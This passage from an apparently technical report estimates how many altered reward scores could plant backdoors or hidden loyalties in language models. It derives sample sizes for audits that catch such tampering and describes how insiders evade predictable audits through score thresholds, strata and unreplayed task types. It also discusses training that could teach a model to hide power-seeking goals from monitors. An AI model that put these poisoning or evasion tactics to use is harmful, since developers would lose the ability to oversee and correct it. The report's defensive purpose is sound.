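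Tampering at one stage can also make a later stage more vulnerable. Sanderson and colleagues found that flipping 5% of the labels used to train a reward model had almost no effect by itself, and that poisoned examples from an earlier stage seemed to stop working after clean reinforcement learning. But the two together produced a working backdoor in the larger models, though not in the smallest. In the training method shown in the table, which learns directly from preference labels, the 0.5% of poisoned refusals amounted to about 22 examples. An auditor who checks only reward scores can't assume that a low *p* is harmless, because the insider may have prepared the model beforehand.

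These percentages are similar to those in older work. *GREAT* (2025), a paper on backdoors in training from human preferences, cites earlier attacks that steered models by poisoning 1% to 5% of the data. But a percentage from a small experiment may not apply to a run a hundred times as long.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

For random errors, the share matters, since J doesn't depend on the length of the run. For planted behavior, several experiments suggest that the number matters more. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models with up to 13 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues got similar results at every dataset size they tried when they kept the number of poisoned prompts the same.

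Lamerton and Roger diluted their poisoned conversations with more and more ordinary ones, but kept the number of poisoned samples shown to the model at about 48,000. The loyalty appeared in 61.5% of tests when the poisoned share was 12.5%, in 64.5% at 6.25% and in 55.5% at 3.125%. These differences are within sampling error. This is good evidence that a fourfold dilution made little difference, but it is not evidence about a thousandfold dilution.

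The number of samples needed also depends on what the attacker wants to teach. In the same training setup, Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 900 samples to make a model reliably respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence. Hu and colleagues show that even a simple behavior can weaken if the number of poisoned documents falls far enough. In single training runs with a rare trigger, cutting the poisoned share from 0.1% to 0.0005% reduced the success rate from 20% to 1.4%, although the smaller share was still 2,500 documents. Because they kept the total amount of text the same, their test can't separate the effect of the number from that of the share.

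Ordinary training data probably does little to dilute a behavior tied to a trigger that never appears in that data. If the insider targets a topic that also appears in honest episodes, those episodes may counteract the altered ones, so the share altered within the topic matters. Suppose 0.1% of the 5-million-episode run, or 5,000 episodes, concerns one politician. If an insider flips half of those scores at random, J for that topic drops to zero, even though *p* for the whole run is only 0.05%. Flipping all 5,000 would reverse the training signal for that topic at a *p* of 0.1%. Honest training on related topics might counteract some of this, because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

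There is also a theoretical reason to expect the necessary share to shrink in long runs. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, analyze attackers who change the rewards themselves in a simplified class of learning problems. The attacker changes the reward only when the learner deviates from the desired behavior, to make that behavior look best. If this is possible, a learner that settles on the best-looking option will deviate less and less often, so total tampering grows more slowly than the run. In other problems such an attack is impossible, and the tampering has to grow in proportion to the run.

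If, for example, the number of altered scores needed for an attack grew with the square root of the number of episodes, an attack would need about 2,200 altered scores in a run of 5 million episodes (0.045%) and about 22,000 in a run of 500 million (0.0045%). Language-model training doesn't satisfy the theory's assumptions, so these figures are only an illustration.

If an attack needs a fixed share, the same sample size works for a run of any length, but if it needs a fixed number, the auditor has to replay twice as many episodes when the run doubles in length. The table below converts the numbers from the experiments into rates, assuming the number needed stays the same.

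| Altered items in the experiment | Run of 500,000 episodes | 5 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| 3,800 doctored answers | 0.76% | 0.076% | 0.0076% |
| 8,000 episodes from poisoned prompts | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.016% |
| 48,000 samples of example conversations | 9.6% | 0.96% | 0.096% |

A model doesn't learn equally well from a document, a conversation and an altered score, so the table is only a rough guide. Assuming a fixed number is safer for an auditor, because it leads to larger samples for long runs.

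### A tiny share of a very large run

Buck Shlegeris, who wrote the Redwood Research review of OpenAI's grading accident, argues that a tiny share of a frontier company's reinforcement learning could still be a lot of training. In one scenario, the model mentions power-seeking goals in its reasoning in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. Over time, the model might learn not to mention such goals. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of all episodes, the episodes with lowered scores would make up 0.0015% of the run. The review gives this figure as 0.015%, which is ten times too high.

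The higher figure does fit another estimate in the review, based on the assumption that the influence reached 1% of the affected episodes. Shlegeris supposes the whole run might have contained ten trillion tokens, of which up to 1.5 billion would have been affected. At 10,000 tokens per episode, that would be 150,000 episodes, almost 20 times as many as Guo and colleagues needed for their backdoor. In the 5-million-episode run, the same rate would affect only 750 episodes.

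Shlegeris thinks it plausible that this is more reinforcement learning than was used in almost any of the research on how quickly such training makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. But the true size of the run is commercially sensitive, and the estimate assumes that an influence one ten-thousandth as strong needs ten thousand times as many episodes to have the same effect. Shlegeris expects this to hold for simple training methods with small updates and knows of no strong evidence against it, but says that the leading companies probably know much more. The assumption matters less for an insider's substitutions, because each one can change a score from 0 to 1.

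OpenAI's own experiments provide some evidence that a low rate has little effect. All but one put pressure on the reasoning in more samples than the accident affected in any released model, and the properties OpenAI examined did not change substantially. Shlegeris finds this convincing for those properties but thinks others, such as rare mentions of bad goals, might change faster. The review tentatively estimates a chance of about 3% that the accident suppressed such mentions.

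### Choosing a rate

A reasonable planning range for a run of 5 million episodes is a substitution rate *p* of 0.01% to 0.1%, or 500 to 5,000 altered scores. This range is a judgment, not a measured threshold.

The upper end is close to the number of doctored answers that Blagoev and colleagues needed, and somewhat below the 8,000 episodes in Guo and colleagues' experiment. An audit that could reliably detect only rates of 1% or more might miss an attack of either size. The lower end is less certain. It is slightly below the number of written examples that Lamerton and Roger needed for a fixed phrase, and an altered score probably affects the model less than an example written for the purpose. But an insider can pick the groups where a change has the most effect, and may already have tampered with an earlier stage of training.

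A subtle loyalty installed through scores alone would probably take more than 5,000 substitutions, so 0.1% is a sensible minimum standard for most audits. The auditor should aim for 0.01% if the model will have access to sensitive systems or if there is evidence of tampering elsewhere. For longer runs, it is safer to keep the same number of altered scores than the same percentage. In a run of 50 million episodes, 500 to 5,000 altered scores would be 0.001% to 0.01%.

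## How many episodes to check

An insider who alters between 500 and 5,000 scores in a run of 5 million episodes changes at most 0.1% of them, so the auditor has to draw enough episodes to make it likely that at least one has an altered score. Nuclear inspectors and designers of storage audits have worked on the same problem for decades, and their formulas apply here with little change.

### The chance of missing every substitution

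Suppose the log contains N episodes, K of them have substituted scores, and the auditor draws n different episodes at random. Assume for now that a replay always exposes a substitution. The first draw lands on an honest episode with probability (N − K) ÷ N. If it does, N − 1 episodes remain and N − K − 1 of them are honest, so the second draw also misses with probability (N − K − 1) ÷ (N − 1). The chance that all n draws miss is the product of n such fractions:

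miss probability = (N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − K − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

In the earlier example with ten episodes, two altered scores and three draws, the probability of drawing neither altered score is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47%. The detection probability is therefore about 53%.

In a large run, taking out a few thousand episodes hardly changes the mix of those left. Every fraction is then close to the first one, which equals 1 − *p*, where *p* is the substitution rate K ÷ N. This gives a much simpler formula:

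miss probability ≈ (1 − p)^n

The later fractions are all slightly smaller than the first, so the approximation overstates the chance of a miss. An auditor who relies on it will check a few more episodes than necessary, which is safer than checking too few.

The error is tiny for a run of realistic size. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, proposed that customers of a storage company check their files by testing random blocks. Their longer paper, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, derives lower and upper limits for the detection probability. With 5,000 altered scores in 5 million episodes and 2,995 draws, those limits are 95.00% and 95.01%.

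### Sample sizes for a fixed rate

To find the sample size, the auditor chooses an acceptable miss probability and solves for n:

n = ln(miss probability) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If *p* is 1% and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a miss, the number of episodes to check is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.1, which the auditor rounds up to 299.

| Substitution rate | Episodes for 95% detection | Episodes for 99% detection |
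|---|---|---|
| 8% | 36 | 56 |
| 1.5% | 199 | 305 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The top two rows correspond to the shares of episodes that Anthropic and OpenAI reported for their accidents with grader inputs, although an auditor would have had to inspect the inputs to notice either one. For low rates, the sample needed is 3 divided by the rate for a 95% chance of detection, and 4.6 divided by the rate for 99%. Going from 95% to 99% therefore takes only about 50% more episodes, while detecting a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

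The number of draws needed does not depend on the size of the run, because each draw has the same probability *p* of landing on an altered episode however many episodes the log holds. At a *p* of 1%, the auditor needs 299 draws whether the log holds 5 million episodes or 500 million.

The size of the run starts to matter when the sample is a sizable part of it. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) describes training the planning model of a robot system on 2,304 episodes, with six attempts at each starting situation. If 23 of those scores were false, the auditor would need 281 checks instead of 299, because each honest episode drawn noticeably raises the share of false ones among the rest. Ateniese and colleagues find that if 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks are corrupted, 460 checks detect the damage with a probability above 99%. By the exact formula, 448 checks are enough.

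### Sample sizes for a fixed number

If an attack needs a certain number of altered scores, however long the run is, the size of the run matters a great deal. The calculation is easier from the other direction. Each altered episode has a chance of n ÷ N of being in the sample, so:

miss probability ≈ (1 − n/N)^K

n ≈ N × (1 − miss probability^(1/K))

Nuclear inspectors use this second formula because they want to detect the loss of a particular quantity of material rather than a percentage. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (IAEA, 1982) gives the example of a fuel plant with 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kilograms of uranium, where inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the theft of 1,500 kilograms. A thief emptying containers would have to falsify the records of at least 75, so the inspectors check 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/75)), or 470 containers.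 A closer approximation in the same manual gives 469. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the agency judges a sample by its chance of including at least one defective item when there are enough defects to add up to a significant quantity.

Suppose an insider has altered 250 scores in the reward log of a run of 5 million episodes, matching the number of poisoned documents that was enough in the experiments on text. A sample of 5,000 episodes, or 0.1% of the run, misses all 250 with probability 0.999^250, or about 78%, so the auditor has only a 22% chance of finding any altered scores. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 60,000 checks, and raising it to 99% takes about 91,000.

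| Altered scores | Run of 500,000 episodes | 5 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5,950 | 59,600 | 596,000 |
| 500 | 2,990 | 29,900 | 299,000 |
| 5,000 | 298 | 2,990 | 29,900 |

*Checks needed for 95% detection, rounded to three digits.*

The share of episodes to check stays almost the same along each row. To detect that 500 scores were altered, the auditor has to check about 0.6% of the episodes, however many there are.

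N has to include every logged episode, even those the training software discarded. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) compares training methods, and in some of its tests a method called DAPO generated 24,576 episodes per step but trained on only 8,192. At that ratio, a run that trained on 5 million episodes would have 15 million in its log, and detecting that 5,000 scores had been altered would take about 9,000 checks instead of 3,000. Five million episodes also seems modest, since a run that trained on 16,384 per step, the most in the comparison, would pass that total in 306 steps.

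### When a replay can miss a substitution

A replay does not always expose a substitution. If a language-model grader gives slightly different scores each time it runs, the auditor has to tolerate small differences, and some altered scores will fall within the tolerance. Let d be the probability that replaying an altered episode exposes it. Each draw then finds a substitution with probability p × d, and the formulas become:

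miss probability ≈ (1 − p × d)^n

n = ln(miss probability) ÷ ln(1 − p × d)

Halving *d* doubles the number of checks needed. When *p* is 0.1%, the auditor needs 2,995 checks if every replay works, 5,990 if half of them work, and about 30,000 if one in ten works.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to catching companies that sell access to a language model but secretly run a cheaper one or bill for text the model never produced. In its example, the company cheats on 10% of requests, and checking a dishonest answer exposes it only 1% of the time. Each audited request then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the company, and about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it. Even a very weak test is enough if the auditor can repeat it thousands of times without raising false alarms.

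The example depends on Guo, Qu and colleagues' assumption that a dishonest company cheats on at least 10% of requests. They reason that the company wants to save money, and cheating on only a handful of requests would save almost nothing. An insider who wants to change a model's behavior has no such reason to cheat often. If *p* were 0.1%, the same weak test would take about 300,000 audits.

If only a few scores were altered, a weak test can miss the tampering even when the auditor replays every episode. For example, if an insider has altered 250 scores and each replay has a 1% chance of exposing one, replaying the entire run detects the tampering with probability 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. If replays never expose a certain kind of tampering, such as a false answer key that the auditor never compares with the original, d is zero for that kind and no sample is large enough. The auditor should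 plan around the least detectable method open to the insider, not the average over all methods.

An insider can try to lower d by making smaller changes, but smaller changes usually have less effect. In the IAEA's fuel plant example, a thief who takes 4 kilograms from each container instead of 20 might get past a crude test. But to collect 1,500 kilograms, the thief has to falsify the records of 375 containers, and inspectors can catch this by measuring only 96 of them with a more accurate instrument.

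The same could hold for reward scores. Suppose an insider raises scores by 0.1 instead of 1 and needs ten times as many changes for the same effect. The insider gains only if d falls by more than a factor of ten. But the effect may not be proportional to the size of the change, because an advantage also depends on how much the scores in a group vary. In a group whose honest scores are nearly equal, even a change of 0.1 can produce a large advantage.

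### What a clean sample supports

Suppose the auditor replays n episodes, every replay would have exposed a substitution, and all the scores match. The auditor can then rule out high substitution rates but not low ones. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 2,995 clean replays the limit is 0.1%, which still allows for 5,000 altered scores in a run of 5 million. After 29,956 it is 0.01%, or 500 scores. If replays detect only a share d of substitutions, the limit rises to about 3 ÷ (n × d). If d is one half, the limit after 2,995 clean replays is 0.2%.

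Inspectors who check plant shipments for pests have the same problem. According to guidance from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), sampling can support a claim that infestation is below a given level, with a known degree of confidence, but it can never prove that a pest is absent.

The 95% means that if 0.1% of the scores were false, 95% of such samples would find at least one. This figure is easy to misread as the chance that a particular run is clean. To calculate that chance, the auditor also needs to know how common tampering is and how many scores an insider would alter.

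In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs with 5 million episodes each, 900 runs are clean and 100 have 5,000 altered scores each. The auditor checks 2,995 episodes in every run. All 900 clean runs pass, along with about five of the others. So about 5 of the 905 runs that pass, or 0.6%, contain altered scores.

If the insiders had altered only 250 scores in each of those 100 runs, about 86 of the 100 would pass. Then 86 of the 986 passing runs, or 8.7%, would contain substitutions, barely below the 10% that the auditor started with. The auditor has done the same work and can report the same upper limit of 0.1% for any of these runs, but here a clean result provides almost no evidence against tampering.

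### Drawing whole groups

Training software often handles the attempts at one prompt as a group. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning system that schedules, stores and discards episodes one group at a time. Auditing by group would be convenient too, because the auditor could check a prompt and its answer key once, replay all 16 attempts and recompute their advantages.

Drawing whole groups works as well as drawing single episodes if each altered score is in a different group. The 5-million-episode run has 312,500 groups of 16. If 5,000 of them contain one altered score each, the auditor needs to draw 186 groups for a 95% chance of catching at least one. That requires 2,976 replays, about the same as drawing episodes singly.

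An insider can make group sampling much less efficient by packing the substitutions into fewer groups. If the same 5,000 altered scores are packed eight to a group, only 625 groups contain any. The auditor then has to draw 1,493 groups and replay 23,888 episodes, eight times as many as before, because finding seven more substitutions in a group adds very little once the first is found. A sample of single episodes still needs only about 2,990 replays, because its chance of a miss doesn't depend on how the altered episodes are arranged.

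An insider might have other reasons to concentrate doctored answers in a few groups, since doing so also made the attack by Blagoev and colleagues work better. Clustering also complicates other kinds of inspection, and NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling* has a separate method for pests that occur in clumps.

The auditor should therefore draw individual episodes and replay only those. To recompute an episode's advantage, the auditor can open the scores of the other attempts in the group without grading them again. Some graders compare the attempts with one another, so the auditor has to replay the whole group. The formulas still apply in that case, but N, K and n are then numbers of groups instead of episodes.

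### Several audits of one run

A developer may want results before training ends. Suppose it divides the run into ten periods of 500,000 episodes, and the auditor seals each period separately and draws 300 episodes from it. If an insider spreads 5,000 altered scores evenly, the chance of missing them all is 0.999^3,000, or 5.0%. If the insider puts all 5,000 in one period, *p* in that period is 1% and the chance is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. Dividing the run into equally sampled periods therefore barely changes the chance of detection.

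The IAEA reports a similar result for thefts from several kinds of material. It planned the inspection of a plant with seven categories of material and tried three ways of dividing a theft of 1,500 kilograms among them. The chance of missing the theft completely was between 4.3% and 4.9% each time, even though the theft from any single category often had a good chance of going unnoticed.

Three hundred checks are not enough to clear a single period, however. If the insider alters 500 scores in one period and none elsewhere, *p* in that period is 0.1% and the auditor has a 26% chance of detecting the tampering. For a 95% chance in every period, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks in each, or 30,000 in total. Detecting 500 altered scores anywhere in the run takes the same total, but auditing by period lets the developer learn of the tampering sooner and return to a checkpoint from before it.

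The auditor can also draw another sample from the same sealed log. If one audit detects the tampering with probability P, then k independent audits detect it with probability:

1 − (1 − P)^k

Lim and Yong apply this to a language model whose computation they divide into 163 chunks. Each audit checks the same two chunks plus three drawn at random from the other 161, so it has a 1.9% chance of including a particular bad chunk among those 161. Reaching a 50% chance takes 37 audits, and reaching 95% takes 160. In the reward log with 250 altered scores, one sample of 5,000 has a 22% chance of including at least one of them, and 12 such samples reach 95%. That is 60,000 checks in total, the same number a single large audit would need to reach 95%.

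Repeated audits strengthen a result only if they examine the same corruption. As Lim and Yong point out, a request that nobody audits again gets one draw. Auditing ten different training runs once each does not make the result for any one of them ten times as strong.

The rounds in *Avalon-M1* show that frequent audits are practical, at least for a developer checking its own work. The automatic searches in those rounds looked for signs such as a second final result, a non-finite score, or a large cluster of sessions with exactly the same score. These searches need no grader, so an outside auditor could run similar ones across a whole reward log. The developers used scores, not random draws, to choose which sessions to examine closely, so the formulas above give no detection probability for that part of the check.

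### The cost of replay

Replaying a random sample of n episodes from a run of N takes about n ÷ N of the original grading work. For the 5-million-episode run, replaying 2,995 episodes takes 0.06% of that work, 30,000 takes 0.6%, and 60,000 takes 1.2%. Running the grader k times on each sampled episode, to measure how much its scores vary, multiplies these figures by k.

The share of the whole training run is smaller still, because the auditor does not have to regenerate the episodes. Generation is slow because a model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. But a reward model can process a finished episode in a single pass, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that in the main reinforcement learning stage of an 8-billion-parameter model, the median step took 462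 seconds, of which generation took 373.

Grading can take very little time. In a shorter first stage of the same project, computing the rewards for 150 steps took a total of 0.003 hours, or about 11 seconds, while the stage used 11 GPU-hours for the smaller of two models and 33 for the larger. With a grader this fast, an auditor has no reason to sample and can replay every score. This leaves no chance of missing a substitution, provided that the auditor has access to all the grader inputs and that replaying a substituted score exposes it.

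Sampling matters most when the grader is a large language model. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes graders that reason about a response in writing before they score it. This makes grading a full language-model workload that competes with generation and training for the same processors. If grading took up a third of a run's computing, replaying all 5 million episodes would add a third to that computing, and replaying 30,000 would add 0.2%.

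Time may be a tighter limit than cost, especially if the grader has to stay on the developer's premises and the auditor has only one isolated machine there. At six seconds per replay, 3,000 episodes take five hours and 30,000 take a little over two days. The 300,000 needed to detect tampering with 500 scores in a run of 50 million would take three weeks, so the auditor would need more machines or a less ambitious target.

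Replaying a grader is also simpler to budget for than repeating training steps, because checking a graded episode requires only its record and the grader, while checking one training step can require repeating several earlier ones.

### Why audits of stored data can check so few blocks

A customer can check an enormous file held by a storage company by testing a few hundred or a few thousand blocks. A similar sample may not be enough for a reward log, because a storage audit relies partly on how the customer prepares the file, and a reward log has no equivalent preparation.

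Random checks can easily miss rare damage, whether in a stored file or a reward log. Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that if the storage company damages only one block, the customer must test a large part of the file to have a good chance of noticing. One lost block can matter, since changing a single bit may ruin an encrypted file.

Their remedy is an error-correcting code, which adds spare blocks that the customer can use to rebuild missing ones. In one design, the customer divides the file into sets of 128 blocks and adds 12 spare blocks to each set. Any 128 of the 140 blocks are enough to recover the set, so the company can destroy data only by damaging at least 13 blocks in the same set.

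A company that knew which blocks were in the same set could damage just 13 of them and would probably escape notice. The customer therefore shuffles and encrypts the blocks to hide the sets. The company then has to choose blocks blindly, and must damage many of them before any one set is likely to lose 13. A random check will almost certainly find some of that damage. For an encoded file of 140,000 blocks, the researchers calculated that testing 1,137 blocks keeps the chance of a successful attack below 1 in 100,000, however many blocks the company deletes.

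*PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) describes a related method that hides random check values in an encrypted file, and gives two examples. If the company storing the file flips three bits, the customer probably won't notice, but an error-correcting code repairs the file. If the company corrupts 20% of the file, the code may be unable to repair it, but each check value has about a one in five chance of exposing the damage, so checking hundreds of them makes detection nearly certain.

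Ateniese and colleagues write the chance of a successful attack as a product:

P(attack) = P(damage) × (1 − P(detection))

In storage, the code makes P(damage) very small whenever the company corrupts too few blocks for the customer to notice. A reward log has no equivalent protection. An insider who alters 250 scores has a 78% chance of going undetected in a sample of 5,000, and whether those scores harm the model depends on how training responds to them, which the auditor doesn't control.

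Adding an error-correcting code to the log wouldn't help. A code can restore data that someone changed after encoding, but here the score is already false when the developer records it. The software would encode the false score, and the spare blocks would all match it. The other records don't contain enough information to reconstruct the right score either, because the grader judged each episode separately. Lim and Yong note the same limit in their audits of language models, where no encoding spreads a single bad chunk into many visible inconsistencies. Strengthening the proof for each chunk they check wouldn't help them detect a bad chunk they never select.

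## How insiders exploit a predictable sampling plan

A randomness beacon keeps the sample secret until after the seal, but the developer and auditor publish the sampling rule before training starts. If the rule gives some episodes a much lower chance of selection than others, an insider can alter the scores of those episodes without knowing the seed or grinding the root.

### Where the checks are rare

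Suppose a run has 1,000,000 episodes, an insider alters 1,000 scores and the auditor replays 3,000 episodes. If every episode has the same chance of selection, the auditor detects at least one altered score with probability 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95%.

Now suppose the auditor first runs automatic searches that flag 150,000 episodes as unusual, perhaps because their scores are extreme or their transcripts very short. The auditor spends 2,400 checks on the flagged episodes and 600 on the other 850,000. An insider who knows what the searches look for alters only episodes that they won't flag:

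miss probability ≈ (1 − 1,000/850,000)^600 ≈ 49%

The detection probability falls to about 51%, although the auditor does the same amount of work.

| Episodes | Number | Checks | Share checked | Detection probability if all 1,000 altered scores are here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150,000 | 2,400 | 1.6% | Over 99.99% |
| Unflagged | 850,000 | 600 | 0.07% | 51% |
| All, with uniform sampling | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% | 95% |

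A subset of episodes that the auditor samples at its own rate is called a stratum. If the auditor checks a share r of a stratum, each altered score in it escapes with a probability of about 1 − r. For an insider who puts K₁ altered scores in the first stratum, K₂ in the second and so on:

miss probability ≈ (1 − r₁)^K₁ × (1 − r₂)^K₂ × …

Moving one altered score from the flagged stratum to the unflagged one replaces a factor of 0.984 with a factor of 0.9993. Every such move raises the chance of a miss, so the insider does best by putting all K scores in the stratum with the lowest rate. If that stratum has fewer than K episodes, the insider fills it and moves on to the next lowest. When the stratum is large enough, the detection probability that the auditor can guarantee depends only on the lowest rate:

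guaranteed detection ≈ 1 − (1 − lowest rate)^K

Every stratum therefore needs a minimum sampling rate. For a 95% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered scores, that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000), or 0.299%. In the example, this means checking 449 flagged episodes and 2,543 unflagged ones, almost the entire budget of 3,000 checks.

The lowest sampling rate can't exceed the average rate, so for a fixed number of checks, no plan has a better guarantee than uniform sampling. An auditor who wants to check suspicious episodes at a higher rate has to run more checks or accept a weaker guarantee. For example, an 80% guarantee requires a minimum rate of 0.161%, or 1,608 checks across the whole log, which leaves 1,392 checks for the auditor to use wherever they seem most useful.

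### Fixed intervals

An auditor who replays every 333rd episode makes about 3,000 checks, spread evenly over the run. An insider who knows the starting point can easily avoid the sampled episodes. Choosing the starting point at random after the seal helps much less than it might seem to.

There are only 333 possible starting points, and each produces a sample of about 3,000 episodes. The insider can put all 1,000 altered scores into one of these samples, for example in episodes 7, 340, 673 and so on. The auditor then finds them only by starting at episode 7, which has a 1 in 333 chance of happening. Each episode is as likely to be selected as in an ordinary random sample, but the draws are no longer independent, so the formulas above don't apply.

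The simplest remedy is to draw every episode separately. An auditor who wants an even spread can instead divide the log into blocks of 333 and pick one episode at random from each, with a new random number for every block. The chance of missing all 1,000 altered scores is then at most about 5%, however the insider arranges them.

Checkpoints create a less obvious weakness when the auditor repeats training from the nearest earlier one up to the selected step, as Xia and colleagues do, because steps soon after a checkpoint are repeated more often than later ones. With a checkpoint every five steps, the auditor repeats the first step if any of the five is selected, but repeats the fifth only if the fifth itself is selected. If the auditor picks ten steps at random from 200, the first step has about a 23% chance of being repeated and the fifth has a 5% chance, so an insider would tamper with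 the fifth. (These figures leave out the extra checks of preceding steps that Xia and colleagues' program sometimes makes.) Repeating the whole interval whenever any of its steps is selected gives all five the 23% chance, but requires five repeated steps per selection instead of an average of three.

### Score thresholds

To save time, an auditor might replay only episodes that score at least 0.9, assuming that high scores shape the model most. An insider can avoid this check by raising the scores of bad answers to only 0.89, and those answers may still influence the model as much as if they had scored 1. If seven of the eight attempts in a group score 0.2 and the altered one scores 0.89, DeepSeek's formula gives the altered attempt an advantage of +2.65. A score of 1 would give the same advantage, because the formula divides by the spread of scores in the group.

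Accounting staff at HealthSouth, a large US healthcare company, appear to have exploited a threshold like this for years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company for overstating its earnings by at least $1.4 billion. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2003) alleges that staff balanced the false earnings with false additions to fixed assets, such as equipment, at the company's many facilities. It alleges that they kept the additions at each facility below the dollar amount above which they knew the outside auditors would question them, and varied the amounts because identical increases would have looked suspicious. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* against five members of the accounting staff alleges that one employee's share of the false entries sometimes came to nearly $80 million a quarter, spread across many accounts.

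Sworn testimony supports the main allegation. Michael Vines, who had worked in HealthSouth's fixed assets department, confirmed at a U.S. House hearing that the auditors did not look at items below $5,000 and that staff moved expenses of up to $4,999 into the asset accounts. The total came to more than $1 billion.

A random sample would have been a good defense against this fraud, unlike a threshold. Splitting $80 million into entries below $5,000 takes more than 16,000 entries. An auditor who checked one entry in 1,000 at random, regardless of size, would have drawn about 16 of the fraudulent entries on average and would almost never have missed them all.

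Auditors can draw a false entry and still fail to recognize it, however. The SEC alleges that when the auditors questioned one addition, staff altered an invoice from another facility to support it. It also alleges that when the auditors asked for asset ledgers, staff produced new versions that replaced a suspicious label with invented assets. A sealed log would have exposed the rewritten ledgers, but not an invoice forged before the log was sealed.

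In a reward audit, scores of every size should be eligible for replay. The auditor can check high scores more often, as long as low and medium scores are still checked at the minimum rate.

### Task types that nobody replays

Some graders are awkward to rerun. A task may need a simulated desktop with particular software, or its prompts may contain private conversations that the developer doesn't want to show anyone. If the auditor leaves out a task type with 100,000 episodes, an insider can alter 1,000 scores there, and replaying all the run's remaining episodes wouldn't expose the changes.

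HealthSouth's internal audits had a gap of this kind. Teresa Sanders, the company's chief auditing officer until 1999, told the U.S. House of Representatives that the internal auditors could examine individual facilities' books but had no access to the corporate books. About ten auditors covered roughly 100 of 1,800 facilities a year. Choosing those 100 at random would not have revealed a false entry in the corporate books, which the company left to its outside auditors.

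Crazy Eddie, an electronics retailer that collapsed in the late 1980s, falsified its stock counts. In *SEC v. Antar*, Judge Ackerman (1998) records that co-founder Eddie Antar admitted having count sheets falsified, which overstated inventory at the end of the 1986 fiscal year by about $10 million. White Collar Fraud's *Sarbanes-Oxley and Crazy Eddie*, a first-person account by a participant in the fraud, recalls that in 1986 and 1987 the auditors did not attend the year-end count at every store, and that employees at many stores counted the stock on their own.

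A minimum sampling rate can be manageable even when the grader is slow. At a rate of 0.3%, a task type with 20,000 episodes needs 60 checks. If each takes ten minutes, the auditor needs ten hours, compared with five hours for 3,000 ordinary replays at six seconds each. Sixty checks give a 95% chance of catching an insider who puts all 1,000 altered scores in this type, because 5% of its scores would then be false. If the auditor can't replay a task type, they should say in the audit result that it doesn't cover that type.

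### Parts of a record that nobody checks

A similar gap can exist within a single record. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a network that pays outside participants to generate episodes for reinforcement learning. Other members, called validators, check a small sample of participants, episodes and positions within the text. At each selected position, the participant must supply a short fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. A guessed fingerprint has at most a 0.16% chance of passing at one position, and the validators test 16 positions.

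Participants had a strong incentive to cut corners, because anyone who produced twice as many valid episodes as a competitor received 16 times the weight when the network shared out rewards. Early in the deployment, the operators saw two kinds of manipulation that passed the fingerprint test. Some participants used a smaller model for part of the work, and others made small changes to the text of their answers. They didn't have to predict which positions the validators would pick, because the fingerprint showed only that the right model had processed the text, not that the model had written it.

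The operators added a second check that measures how likely the right model would have been to choose each word. Honest work occasionally fails this check, so they penalize a participant only when a significant fraction of the sampled episodes fail. They acknowledge they have not yet formally ruled out every attack.

The post shows people adapting to a known check in a live reinforcement learning system, but it doesn't report how many participants cheated, so it isn't evidence of how common cheating is. An insider who alters reward scores would likewise look for a field that the auditor never checks, which is another reason to compare every field in a sampled record with an independent value.

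### Audits that end too early

If the auditor seals the log after 900,000 episodes and training continues to 1,000,000, the insider can wait and make all 1,000 substitutions in the last 100,000. Waiting also leaves fewer honest episodes afterward that might undo the substitutions' effect.

Late changes were part of the HealthSouth fraud too. Diana Henze, who combined the company's accounts each quarter, told the U.S. House of Representatives that managers repeatedly asked to have the books reopened for more entries after the accounts had seemed complete. She said these entries always raised earnings to match what analysts expected.

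The audited log should therefore run up to the last weight update before release, including any short round of training the developer adds at the end. Such a round may need a higher sampling rate than the rest of the run. If the round has 10,000 episodes and 100 altered scores would be enough to do harm, the auditor needs to check about 300 episodes, or 3% of the round, for a 95% chance of detection.

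An audit can also stop too early within the sample. For example, the program by Xia and colleagues stopped at a false report and never reached the skipped update. An insider could exploit this by planting a small error with an innocent explanation early in the log, hoping that everyone would treat it as the whole problem. The auditor should replay the entire sample, even after finding a mismatch.

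### What an insider learns from earlier audits

Even if an auditor keeps the weights secret to protect a weighted plan, insiders can see which records the auditor picked, because the developer has to open them.

Insiders don't need many audits to work out the plan. If computer-use tasks make up 10% of a run and the auditor samples uniformly, the chance that the first 50 draws include none is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An insider who sees none in 50 draws can therefore be fairly sure that the auditor avoids computer-use tasks. In the earlier example, a single audit would show that four-fifths of the checks went to 15% of the episodes. The auditor should choose a plan that would still work if everyone knew it.

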